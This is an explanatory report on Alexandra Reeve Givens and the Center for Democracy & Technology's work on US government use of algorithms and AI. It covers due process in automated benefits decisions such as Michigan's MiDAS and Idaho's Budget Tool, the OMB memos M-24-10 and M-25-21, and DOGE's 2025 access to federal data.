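# Alexandra Reeve Givens on Government Use of AI in Benefits, Law Enforcement and National Security

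## Automated decisions in public benefits

Alexandra Reeve Givens is President and CEO of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C. that has worked on civil rights and civil liberties in technology since 1994. CDT publishes research, advises federal and state policymakers, and presses technology companies to protect their users. Much of Givens's public work concerns the use of artificial intelligence by US government agencies, and she came to part of that subject through disability rights. Before CDT, she worked at Georgetown University, where she started a project on disability and algorithmic fairness with support from the Ford Foundation. On a CDT podcast, she recalled that the debate about biased algorithms had covered race and gender but largely omitted disability. She brought the project to CDT because it already had access to Congress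 and to companies.

Many disabled people depend on public benefits such as unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. States began using software to run parts of these programs well before the current wave of AI. Some of that software uses machine learning, and some applies a fixed formula. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report that CDT published with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, treats both kinds together because they tend to harm people in similar ways.

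### What government owes a person before it cuts a benefit

Due process is the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied the rule to welfare, holding that recipients have a right to "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons for termination" and to a hearing before the payments stop. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) add that the same reasoning covers a reduction in benefits in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, CDT's study of the case law. Notice here means telling a person that the agency has made a decision, why it did so, and how to contest it. One federal appeals court requires enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense."

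Six years after *Goldberg*, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court gave judges a way to decide how much procedure is enough. They weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take something away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

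The Court ruled against Eldridge, holding that the government could stop Social Security disability payments without an oral hearing beforehand, since the decision rested largely on medical documents and a full hearing was available afterward. The Constitution therefore does not guarantee a prior hearing for every benefit. Whether one is required depends a good deal on how often the existing procedure gets the answer wrong, which can be measured when the procedure is software.

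On March 8, 2023, Givens testified before the Senate committee that oversees homeland security and government operations. *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) describes three uses of AI in benefits programs: checking identity, detecting fraud and deciding eligibility.

### Identity checks

Several states used face matching to verify the identity of people applying for benefits online. The applicant takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photo on file at the motor vehicle department. Givens told the senators that the check failed for people who did not know how to take a suitable selfie or whose phones were not advanced enough. They then waited days or weeks for a human representative. She warned that some biometric systems work less well for some groups than for others, although she acknowledged that face recognition had improved and that one-to-one matching raises different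 accuracy concerns from other uses. She was also concerned about the theft of biometric data, because people cannot replace their faces after a breach.

Her largest number comes from California, which suspended 1.4 million unemployment accounts on a New Year's Eve and required the holders to verify their identity again through ID.me, a private company. Many found the process difficult and waited weeks for their accounts to reopen. Givens gave no figure for failed face matches. The state stopped paying honest claimants before it checked their identity again, which reverses the order that *Goldberg* set for welfare.

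Givens recommended that program managers using identity checks offer an efficient alternative way to prove identity, protect the data, and set clear standards for buying and auditing outside products. She also suggested that they consider ordinary cybersecurity measures, which intrude less on each applicant, to counter large organized attacks.

### Fraud detection in Michigan

Givens's main example of fraud detection was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. By her account, it wrongly classified 20,000 to 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent, partly because of errors in linking databases. The state garnished wages and levied bank accounts, and some people went bankrupt.

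*Code and Consequences* (Gilman 2026), a law professor's study of fraud-detection algorithms, gives the fullest account of how this happened. The agency had failed to convert its old records accurately, and MiDAS did not take in some of the newer paper documents. The software also spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. For example, a hypothetical worker might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then lose the job. The software would average those earnings to $500 a week, so when the worker truthfully reported earning nothing in week ten, it would detect a $500 discrepancy.

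MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It was searching back over six years, so many of these people had long since stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or call to alert them. If the claimant did not answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Benefits ended at once, and the state demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the original sum, plus interest. The demand letter did not explain the facts behind the finding, and it often went to the wrong address. Claimants had thirty days to appeal, but most learned of the finding after the deadline. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered. It had laid off a third of its staff when it adopted the system, including nearly the whole fraud investigation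 unit.

Some of this comes from a federal appeals court's summary of the claimants' allegations. But according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state later acknowledged the central point, that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

State auditors reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud findings and judged 93% of them wrong. Gilman's introduction applies that percentage to all of the more than 40,000 accusations, though the review didn't cover them all. Ninety-three percent of 22,000 is about 20,500, which is close to the bottom of Givens's range. The top of her range is roughly the number of people accused. The true figure depends on how many of the unreviewed findings were also wrong. The evidence on bankruptcies is weaker still, since Gilman gives more than 1,000 in one place and more than 11,000 in another.

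Compensation came slowly. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of a class action over the seizure of property without due process. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people had joined the class, an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. A separate case, over repayments the state collected before resolving people's appeals, settled for $55 million. Two of the private contractors paid a total of $180,000. Michigan had also refunded $20.8 million in 2017, the year its legislature required human involvement in fraud findings.

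### Eligibility and home care

Givens relied on the 2020 study by Brown and colleagues for the third use, deciding who qualifies for benefits and for how much. The study concerns Medicaid home- and community-based services, which pay for help with eating, dressing, moving and similar tasks so that disabled people can live at home instead of in an institution.

Idaho's case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, shows most clearly how such a tool worked. Under a program the state adopted in 2011, an assessor filled in a proprietary form that scored a person's need for help with feeding, toileting, dressing and other functions. The assessor typed the scores into a digital Budget Tool, which calculated a dollar amount. Program managers could raise that amount only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and the state did not define that phrase. More than 4,000 people with intellectual and developmental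 disabilities belonged to the class that sued. One of them, Larkin Seiler, has cerebral palsy and works for an engineering firm. His annual budget fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012.

The judge found problems with both the formula and the way the state used it. Idaho had 3,512 participant records but built the formula from the 733 it considered complete and reliable. Assessors copied information by hand from about seventeen pages onto worksheets, with what the judge called a "high likelihood of human error." The state knew it needed to recalibrate the tool every year but did not. It had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. Participants received no explanation for a denial and had no written standards to consult when they appealed. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, the court held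 that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights."

The judge ordered Idaho to explain its reductions, let participants see the parts of the assessment booklet they needed for a challenge, and ensure that each had a suitable representative. He did not require the notices to mention the Budget Tool. A federal judge in Arkansas required notices to refer to the relevant assessment items and the algorithm, but not to describe the algorithm's design exhaustively. The two courts agreed that people must learn why their benefits were cut, but differed on whether that explanation must include the software. In the podcast, Givens described these as some of the first cases in which courts had to decide what makes an algorithm explainable and how often a state must check its results.

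A second legal argument against automated benefits decisions also came from Arkansas, where a new tool cut the weekly care hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 to 32 although his condition had not changed. Tammy Dobbs, another recipient, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that she lost three of her eight daily hours and went through months of missed baths and bad food (*Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans*, published in The Star). Ledgerwood won in the state courts because the agency's proposed rule had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgment. Four days after the court blocked the tool, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using it, and the court blocked that too. The state later reinstated an amended version through the proper procedure and gave up the system only when the legislature forced it to.

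In *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia explained that a contractor interviewed participants and ran the results through a proprietary algorithm to produce each budget. The state kept the factors and their weights secret. The judge granted the named plaintiffs a preliminary injunction because people could not meaningfully challenge a method they could not see, but did not hold that the budgets themselves were wrong. In Oregon, plaintiffs alleged that a hidden formula reduced services for people whose needs had stayed the same or grown. That case was still pending when Brown and colleagues wrote.

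Givens oversimplified when she told the senators that rulings from all four states had found due process violations. Idaho fits her description well, and West Virginia fits it on the narrower question of secrecy. Arkansas had a due process ruling about notice, but the decision that stopped the tool was about rulemaking. Her source had no final ruling from Oregon to report.

Broader evidence supports the pattern she described. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 court dockets and traced wrong outcomes to the step where someone turns a statute's requirements into code. Dockets include only the failures that people litigated, so they can't be used to calculate how often benefits software fails overall.

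### Would a human appeal help?

One safeguard in Givens's testimony is a rapid appeal to a human before anyone suspected of fraud faces a penalty. To test this safeguard, suppose a state receives 1,000,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent. Its software catches 95% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

- Of 10,000 fraudulent claims, the software flags 9,500.
- Of 990,000 honest claims, it flags 49,500.
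- It therefore flags 59,000 claims in all, and about 84% of those are honest.

Most of the people the software flags are innocent, even though it is right 95% of the time about either kind of claim, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. The innocent share falls as fraud becomes more common. Gilman cites a federal estimate that fraud took 11% to 15% of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, and she attributes most of it to organized criminals using stolen identities. If 10% of the claims in the example were fraudulent, the software would flag 95,000 fraudulent claims and 45,000 honest ones, so about 32% of the people flagged would be innocent. Fraud detection looks far more reasonable at that rate, although 45,000 honest people would still need a way to contest the accusation.

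In the 1% case, automatic penalties would fall on 49,500 honest claimants. A right to appeal first would help only those who receive the notice, understand it and contest it in time. If one honest claimant in five did so, an assumption that does not look pessimistic after Michigan, 39,600 honest people would still lose money even if every appeal succeeded.

The alternative is for an official to review every flag before the agency imposes any penalty. At an hour per case, the 59,000 reviews would take about thirty full-time staff a year. The reviewers must also be willing to overrule the software. If they wrongly confirm one honest claim in five, 9,900 innocent people still face a penalty, slightly more than the number of real frauds that the software found. Even so, mandatory review protects many more people than an appeal that claimants must start themselves. Under *Mathews*, the risk of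 error is high, the additional safeguard is very valuable, and a state can estimate its cost in advance.

Human review has to be done by an official who has the information and the power to change the result. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also ask for time, training and dedicated staff to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice even when other evidence points against it. They concede that existing research does not settle which form of oversight works best in benefits programs, although nearly everyone in this debate relies heavily on the human reviewer.

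Givens did not present all of the remedies in her 2023 testimony as her own demands:

| Remedy | Recommended by Givens directly | Reported by Givens as advocates' demand |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes, for AI in high-risk settings generally | Yes, for fraud and eligibility tools |
| Procurement reform | Yes, for identity checks and federal purchasing | Yes, for fraud and eligibility tools |
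| Recurring audits where a tool is in use | Yes, in her discussion of hiring tools | No |
| Rapid human appeal before a penalty | No | Yes, for suspected fraud |

Givens clearly sympathized with the demand for appeals, since she called such safeguards reasonable and listed the lack of human review among the failures in the Medicaid cases. But the advocates she cited made the specific demand. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the Idaho plaintiffs, was blunter in his Senate testimony that May, asking for federal regulation of whether and how government programs use automated decisions.

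### The case for faster decisions

Human caseworkers also make mistakes and can be very slow. In *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that some 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on Social Security disability benefits. They propose that AI do preliminary reviews of the documents so that eligible people get an answer sooner. They are critical of the Department of Government Efficiency, the 2025 cost-cutting unit, and attach their own conditions to the proposal, including public disclosure of each use and enforcement by independent inspectors.

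This is a serious objection to opposing all use of AI in benefits. People go without a benefit while they wait for it, and an extra layer of review can lengthen the wait. The older cases also don't tell us much about how accurately a current model would read a medical file, because Idaho's formula was in an Excel spreadsheet and MiDAS's error involved an average. Schneier and Sanders cite no trial in which AI shortened the disability backlog, but the proposal is plausible.

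A more accurate model would not, however, have resolved the complaint in the court cases. Fewer people in Michigan would have been wrongly accused, but those who were would still have had a questionnaire in an account they never opened. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also point out that, compared with ordinary human error, failed automation harms more people at once, has causes that are harder to find, and leaves the people affected with more trouble contesting and correcting the result. Givens made a similar point about hiring, where software replaces the risk of one bad reviewer with the risk of repeating the same fault at scale.

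The two positions are compatible if agencies treat approvals and denials differently. Software could sort files and speed the approval of clear cases, where a mistake costs the program some money. An official would decide every denial, cut and accusation. The hours saved on easy approvals would give staff more time for these decisions.

### Later evidence

Gilman doubts that due process is enough by itself. Hearings deal with one person at a time, while a faulty rule affects thousands, and a hearing achieves little if nobody can examine the software. Remedies also arrive years after the harm. Michigan's experience supports her on that last point, and perhaps on the durability of reform too. The state agreed in a 2017 settlement to have a person review each fraud allegation, but as of 2025 litigants were alleging that it had broken the agreement. Gilman would keep human oversight but add testing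 before deployment, mandatory data reporting, and a say for claimants in the system's design. Elizabeth Laird, CDT's director of equity in civic technology, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2025 that the old questions about accuracy and bias remained open, and that the difference now was the potential scale.

Givens testified before Congress again on January 14, 2026, this time to the House education and workforce committee. *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2026) covers jobs and schools and does not revisit the benefits cases, but public schools also decide what individual people will receive. Federal law entitles each eligible child with a disability to an education plan that meets that child's own needs. In CDT's survey, 57% of licensed special education teachers had used AI to help develop these or similar plans in the 2024–25 school year, and 15% had used it to write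 a plan in full. Givens questioned whether a plan written that way is truly individualized, much as the Medicaid plaintiffs had questioned budgets produced by a formula. She also reported that most of the parents and students involved thought using AI for these plans was a good idea.

She also described software that monitors students' online activity, which nine in ten teachers said their schools used. A quarter of the teachers at those schools knew of a student whom law enforcement had contacted as a result. She proposed that schools consult parents and community members on the design and use of AI and take their views into account. The White House already required federal agencies to seek public feedback on their AI, and Givens wanted state and local bodies to meet the same standard.

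## White House rules for AI in federal agencies

In her 2023 testimony, Givens also urged the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that gives federal agencies binding instructions, to issue its AI guidance without delay. She wanted agencies to lead by example in how they buy and use AI. The guidance was already late. Congress had ordered it in 2020 and, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), essentially repeated the order in 2022 because OMB had not yet issued a memo.

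The White House published a draft on November 1, 2023, and took public comments. It issued the final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

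Both memos reserve their main safeguards for AI with serious effects on people. M-24-10 divided such AI into two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and M-25-21 merged them into one called high-impact AI. An agency that can't provide the safeguards must stop using the AI unless an exception applies.

### What an agency must do

Suppose a federal agency pays disability benefits and buys a model that scores how likely each recipient is to still qualify. A caseworker looks at the score and decides whether to end the payments. Under the 2025 memo, the agency would go through these steps:

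1. **Classify the tool.** It is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes this for a list of purposes, including decisions about continued eligibility for benefits.
2. **Test it before use.** If the vendor won't share the code, the agency can query the product and study the outputs.
3. **Assess its impact.** The agency records the expected benefit compared with its existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool comments, and an official signs to accept the risk.
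4. **Monitor it.** Staff look for falling performance, unforeseen problems and possible violations of civil rights or privacy law.
5. **Provide human oversight.** The agency trains the caseworkers to interpret the scores and decides what supervision the tool needs.
6. **Offer an appeal.** People affected get timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate," through an existing process if there is one.

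Much depends on whether the tool counts as high-impact. The agency might argue that it doesn't, because the caseworker makes the decision and the score is only one input. Human involvement does not by itself exempt a tool, but OMB accepts that a tool used for a listed purpose can fall outside the category if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

The presumption has also become narrower with each version. In the draft, it applied to AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" a listed decision. M-24-10 changed "meaningfully" to "significantly," and M-25-21 presumes a use to be high-impact only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A score that often sways the caseworker but doesn't determine the outcome would have fallen under the 2024 presumption, but under the 2025 wording the agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for the decision.

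Both memos exclude software that only follows rules written by people from their definition of AI. They include simple statistical models, among them, as Friedler and Selbst point out, linear and logistic regression. Idaho's budget formula would probably qualify as AI because the state built it from participants' records, while Michigan's earnings-averaging rule probably would not. However, both were state systems, and the memos bind only federal agencies.

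### What CDT wanted from the draft

In comments filed on December 5, 2023, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) praised the draft and asked for a long list of changes. A comparison with the final memo shows mixed results:

| CDT's request | Result in M-24-10 |
|---|---|
| Keep every listed purpose | Mostly; OMB dropped responses to insider threats |
| List surveillance of public housing tenants | Yes |
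| List more immigration enforcement uses, including biometric collection and use of credit bureaus | Partly; OMB widened the immigration entry but did not mention credit bureaus |
| List tools that interfere with union organizing | No |
| Compare AI with non-AI options | Partly; required where an agency can't measure the benefit in numbers |
| Require a search for less discriminatory models | No |
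| Adopt a strong presumption against waivers and publish the reasons for them | No presumption, but agencies must publish a summary and justification |
| Cover AI paid for by federal grants | No; OMB only encouraged agencies to consider it |
| Create a classified inventory for oversight bodies | No |

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) can't take sole credit for the successes. It and eight other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, compiled their overlapping demands in CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*.

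The refusal on grants was probably the most important for people who depend on benefits. CDT gave the example of public housing authorities that bought cameras with federal safety grants and then used them to monitor and discipline residents. States also run Medicaid partly with federal money, so a rule that applied to federal funding could have covered home-care algorithms like those in Idaho and Arkansas.

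Some of the gains were short-lived. The 2025 list mentions access to public housing but not the monitoring of tenants. The comparison with alternatives remains in a different form, and agencies must now compare a tool's expected benefit with their existing process.

### The two memos clause by clause

| Clause | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people that a service relies on AI, and notify them when it leads to a decision against them | No equivalent clause |
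| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Discrimination | Test for significant disparities between demographic groups, reduce harmful ones and keep monitoring | Document possible civil rights effects and plans to reduce them; monitor for legal violations |
| Waivers | Written finding by the Chief AI Officer, report to OMB, yearly certification, public summary | The same |
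| Public inventory | Yearly, identifying rights- and safety-impacting uses and their risks | Yearly, with the details left to OMB's instructions |

The imagined benefits tool might wrongly flag a woman whose disability has not changed, and the caseworker might then end her payments. M-24-10 would have required the agency to tell her that AI had contributed to the decision, how to contact the agency, and how to appeal if she had that right. She could also have asked for a human alternative to the tool, if one was practicable. Under M-25-21 she can still appeal, but she may never learn that AI contributed to the decision.

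Due process still entitles a person denied benefits to reasons, but after the Idaho and Arkansas rulings it is unclear whether those reasons must mention the software used in the decision. The White House memo M-24-10 had settled that question for federal agencies by requiring notice. Without that requirement, the person might dispute the caseworker's judgment when the real problem is a bad record in the model's data.

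The memos' discrimination clauses would also lead agencies to do different work. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 4% of all recipients but 8% of those with a psychiatric disability. M-24-10 required agencies to look for such gaps. M-25-21 requires an agency to document the possible effects on civil rights and any plan to prevent unlawful discrimination, but it does not require the agency to compare error rates by group. A careful agency would make that comparison anyway, but others could complete the form without finding the gap.

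Under the 2024 protections, the woman would have had no right to opt out if the agency used the tool only to detect fraud, although she would still have received notice of an adverse decision. Many of the clauses also applied only "where practicable."

Both memos let a Chief AI Officer waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." This wording doesn't support the claim in *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, that the 2025 waiver standard is broader and more permissive.

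The more important loosening is a new exemption for pilots. An agency can skip the minimum practices for a pilot if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply them where practicable. OMB gives no numbers for either limit. The agency in the example might try the tool on 20,000 recipients for six months and call that a pilot. M-24-10 also encouraged pilots, but it exempted only procurement evaluations and controlled tests, not use on real cases.

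### How much survived?

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the differences. They trace both memos to a decade of work on civil rights and algorithms, which led to the Biden White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and then to M-24-10. In their view, the two biggest changes in 2025 were a more explicit focus on managing risk and a lower priority for bias and equity. Friedler helped write the *Blueprint* and contributed to M-24-10, so she has some stake in showing that the work lasted. But the texts support the main claim, since the 2025 memo still requires testing, impact assessments, human oversight and the shutdown of noncompliant tools.

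The ACLU found that several safeguards remained, while the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said the new memo left civil rights behind. These views conflict less than they seem to, because OMB kept most of what agencies must do internally but removed much of what they owed directly to the people affected.

It also shortened the list of presumed uses, dropping election systems, emotion detection, child welfare decisions and a long entry on education. These uses can still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, but agencies no longer presume that they do.

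Immigration is harder to assess. M-24-10 had a separate entry that included tracking people's location for immigration purposes and forecasting migration. The 2025 entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the United States. Location tracking, face matching and social media monitoring now appear only under "law enforcement contexts." CDT had warned in 2023 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement investigates civil and administrative violations as well as crimes, and that the draft did not clearly cover some of this work. The 2025 wording does not resolve that ambiguity.

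### National security and law enforcement

Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies also do not have to follow the minimum practices for their other AI, though OMB encourages them to. The Department of Defense does not have to list its individual uses of AI. M-24-10 required it to publish aggregate figures, but M-25-21 dropped that requirement.

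OMB justifies the exemption by saying that other policies govern these systems. In the joint Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) list, the ACLU, the Brennan Center and others asked OMB to reconsider, particularly for "dual-use" systems that serve both national security and ordinary purposes. OMB kept the exemption. CDT itself made a more modest request for a classified inventory that congressional intelligence committees and other overseers could read. That seems a reasonable compromise, since it would not have exposed secrets to the public.

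Police and immigration agencies have no blanket exemption. The 2025 list of presumed high-impact uses includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime and matching faces. These agencies can apply for waivers on the same terms as any other, but it is easier to argue that a manhunt involves "critical agency operations" than that a benefits office's work does. The agency's own Chief AI Officer decides, and M-25-21 also makes it that officer's job to "champion" the agency's AI goals. OMB receives a report within 30 days but does not have to approve the waiver first.

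Publication is the main outside check, but agencies don't have to publish anything that law or government policy keeps confidential. Langevin lists the waivers at the Department of Homeland Security as undisclosed.

### The objection from procedural burden

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, made the Trump administration's case for the new memo in a White House statement (2025). He said agencies had fallen behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

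Delay can do harm. The Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program uses predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If paperwork delays a useful update to such a model by six months, people who needed a call may not get one. Langevin, who favors strong safeguards, also reports that agencies and vendors have trouble fitting AI rules into the existing procurement process.

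M-24-10 partly addressed this. It required the full set of practices only for rights- and safety-impacting AI, allowed extensions of up to a year, and permitted a waiver where a safeguard would increase the risk to people. An agency with a lifesaving tool could have used that waiver. The required practices also produce information that a competent agency would want anyway. Michigan, for example, would have saved a great deal of money by first testing its fraud system on old cases.

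The objection is stronger against paperwork that nobody has time to do properly. About 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, and the administration cut some of its specialist technology teams. An impact assessment by someone who doesn't understand the model will delay a good tool without stopping a bad one. This is a good reason to hire reviewers but a weaker reason to drop individual notice, which takes little extra work when an agency is already sending a letter.

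### Have agencies complied?

Agencies listed about 700 uses of AI in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024. Use was surely growing, but some of the increase probably reflects better reporting. A Stanford study that CDT cited found that about three-quarters of the agencies potentially required to publish an inventory had not done so. CDT's own 2023 review found entries too vague to explain what a tool did. One from the National Institutes of Health read, in full, "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats."

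Among other deadlines, M-25-21 gave agencies 180 days, until September 30, 2025, to publish compliance plans. According to Langevin, most plans appeared in September and October, so the October ones were late. The plans varied in quality. The Department of Labor had an impact assessment form with risk categories, while the small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C. was still writing its waiver policy.

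The more important deadline was April 3, 2026, by which agencies had to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI. Langevin wrote three weeks earlier, so her survey is evidence of how agencies were preparing, not of whether their tools met the requirements. She does give reason to doubt compliance, citing a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

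Replacing the memo also caused delay. M-24-10's safeguards became mandatory on December 1, 2024, and OMB rescinded them four months later. Agencies then had another year to document compliance with the replacement memo.

### What a memo can't do

A new administration can rescind a memo without a vote in Congress, as one did in 2025. The laws of 2020 and 2022 require OMB to issue guidance but leave most of its content to the president's staff. The woman in the example also cannot sue her agency for ignoring the rules, because both memos state that they do not "create rights or obligations for the public." She would have to rely on due process or another law.

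Congress could make the safeguards permanent. In a panel discussion after the November 2026 midterm elections, published by Hendrix (2026) in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, Givens spoke about Congress's inaction. She said that people keep hearing about a massive transformation while lawmakers "sit idly by" without providing "meaningful guardrails," and that "the American people want action." She was speaking about technology and the economy in general, not about AI in federal agencies.

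Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries members have promised, with categories for government technology and surveillance by immigration agencies. Committees will be able to subpoena records, potentially including waivers that agencies have not disclosed. Turning the safeguards into law would be much harder, because a bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

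## The 2025 drive to pool and automate federal data

The White House memos govern how agencies use AI, but the Privacy Act of 1974 governs the personal records that the AI would process. Congress passed the act after Watergate to limit how federal agencies keep, use and share information about individuals. In 2025 the Trump administration gave staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to databases across the government, then ordered agencies to combine their records. Much of the argument since has been about whether the Privacy Act allowed this.

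### What happened

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025. The order renamed an existing White House technology office and required each agency to set up a DOGE team of at least four people and to give DOGE "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" as far as the law allowed. The stated purpose was to modernize federal software.

In *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructs what followed at two departments, largely from their own answers to the plaintiffs' questions. Luke Farritor, a recent hire at another agency, joined the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on January 21. On his second day, HHS made him an administrator of its grant payment system, which holds Social Security numbers. Over the next few weeks, HHS gave him access to eight more sensitive systems, and he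 used two of them.

DOGE staff arrived at other agencies about the same time. The Treasury gave one of them, Marko Elez, permission to edit part of the federal payment system and later called this a mistake. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) opened its records on federal employees, retirees and job applicants to DOGE. At the Social Security Administration, career officials resigned after resisting DOGE's request, and a new acting head granted it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a New York Times report that the administration had fired the previous acting commissioner, Michelle King, for her resistance.

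A second order, on February 26, shifted DOGE's focus to cutting contracts and grants. HHS then gave DOGE staff access to a database of Medicare patients' names, medical notes and diagnosis codes, although it isn't obvious why reviewing contracts would require this information.

The third order, on March 20, told agencies to eliminate "information silos" by sharing and consolidating their unclassified records. It singled out unemployment insurance claims, which the Labor Department's inspector general had kept under strict controls. The next day, the department gave two DOGE staff members access to the claimants' names, Social Security numbers and bank details. The order also sought "unfettered access" to state data from programs with federal funding. Elizabeth Laird of CDT called that demand a "significant shift," in remarks that Currier reproduced on an ethics blog. Crump writes in *The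 government’s massive data dragnet isn’t about efficiency — it’s about fear* that after the administration sought data on food stamp and Medicaid recipients, states sued, fearing that eligible people would stop applying.

In April 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed on terms for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to give immigration authorities the addresses of people under criminal investigation. The legality of this sharing depends mainly on a separate statute that protects tax records and allows disclosure only in specific circumstances. *Immigration, DOGE, and Data Privacy* (2025), published a month later by the Center for Democracy & Technology and The Leadership Conference, warned that even mundane administrative data can put immigrants at risk, because enforcement agencies often need it only to find out where someone lives.

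### Admissions and unconfirmed reports

The government has confirmed some of the most serious allegations about Social Security data. Charles Borges, a whistleblower at the Social Security Administration, disclosed in 2025 that DOGE staff were using Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for its data. The Justice Department admitted this in a January 2026 court filing, described in *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Office of Rep. Larson, 2026). The agency could not determine what the staff had shared or whether the data was still on the server.

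In the same filing, the government corrected six misstatements it had made to the court, by law professor Steve Vladeck's count. It also disclosed that two DOGE staff members had been in touch with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. One had signed an agreement that may have included plans to match Social Security data to voter rolls. The Social Security Administration later told senators that its acting chief information officer had signed the agreement and that new leadership had since tightened controls.

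Congressional auditors examined DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems. In EPIC's *GAO report on DOGE payments access ‘just the tip of the iceberg’* (2026), a lawyer for the privacy group says the Treasury never obtained a signed access agreement from one DOGE employee, who later disclosed unencrypted personal data. EPIC has sued over DOGE's access, so this is an opponent's reading of the audit.

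The evidence about AI is much weaker. In February 2025, the Washington Post, citing people with knowledge of DOGE's work, reported that DOGE was running Education Department spending records through AI software on Microsoft's cloud. Other outlets reported that a DOGE chatbot used a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and that DOGE would use AI to assess emails in which federal workers justified their jobs. *How DOGE is using AI in government* (West and Stanger, 2025) also relied on such reports, as did Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) in discussing a possible central database. The main court rulings concern who could open the records and do not establish what any AI system did with them.

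### CDT's criticism

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, set out their objections in *DOGE and Government Data Privacy* on March 17, 2025, three days before the information-silos order. They counted 14 lawsuits alleging violations of six federal privacy protections at eight agencies. They warned of identity theft, misuse of personal data, and exposure of confidential government work. They also argued that AI could mistakenly cut people off from Social Security, Medicare or Medicaid if nobody tested it properly, but accepted that data and AI can have a legitimate role in making government efficient.

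Most of the fact sheet's evidence came from recent press reports. It also quoted Judge Deborah Boardman's finding that the disclosures caused irreparable harm, but an appeals court later threw out her injunction. The fact sheet's list of unanswered questions has held up better. One was whether DOGE staff were really employees of the agencies whose data they used, which became a central issue in court. Another was whether anyone had moved the data elsewhere, which turned out to have happened at Social Security. There is still no public answer to its questions about whether DOGE had evaluated its AI tools and how it corrected their errors.

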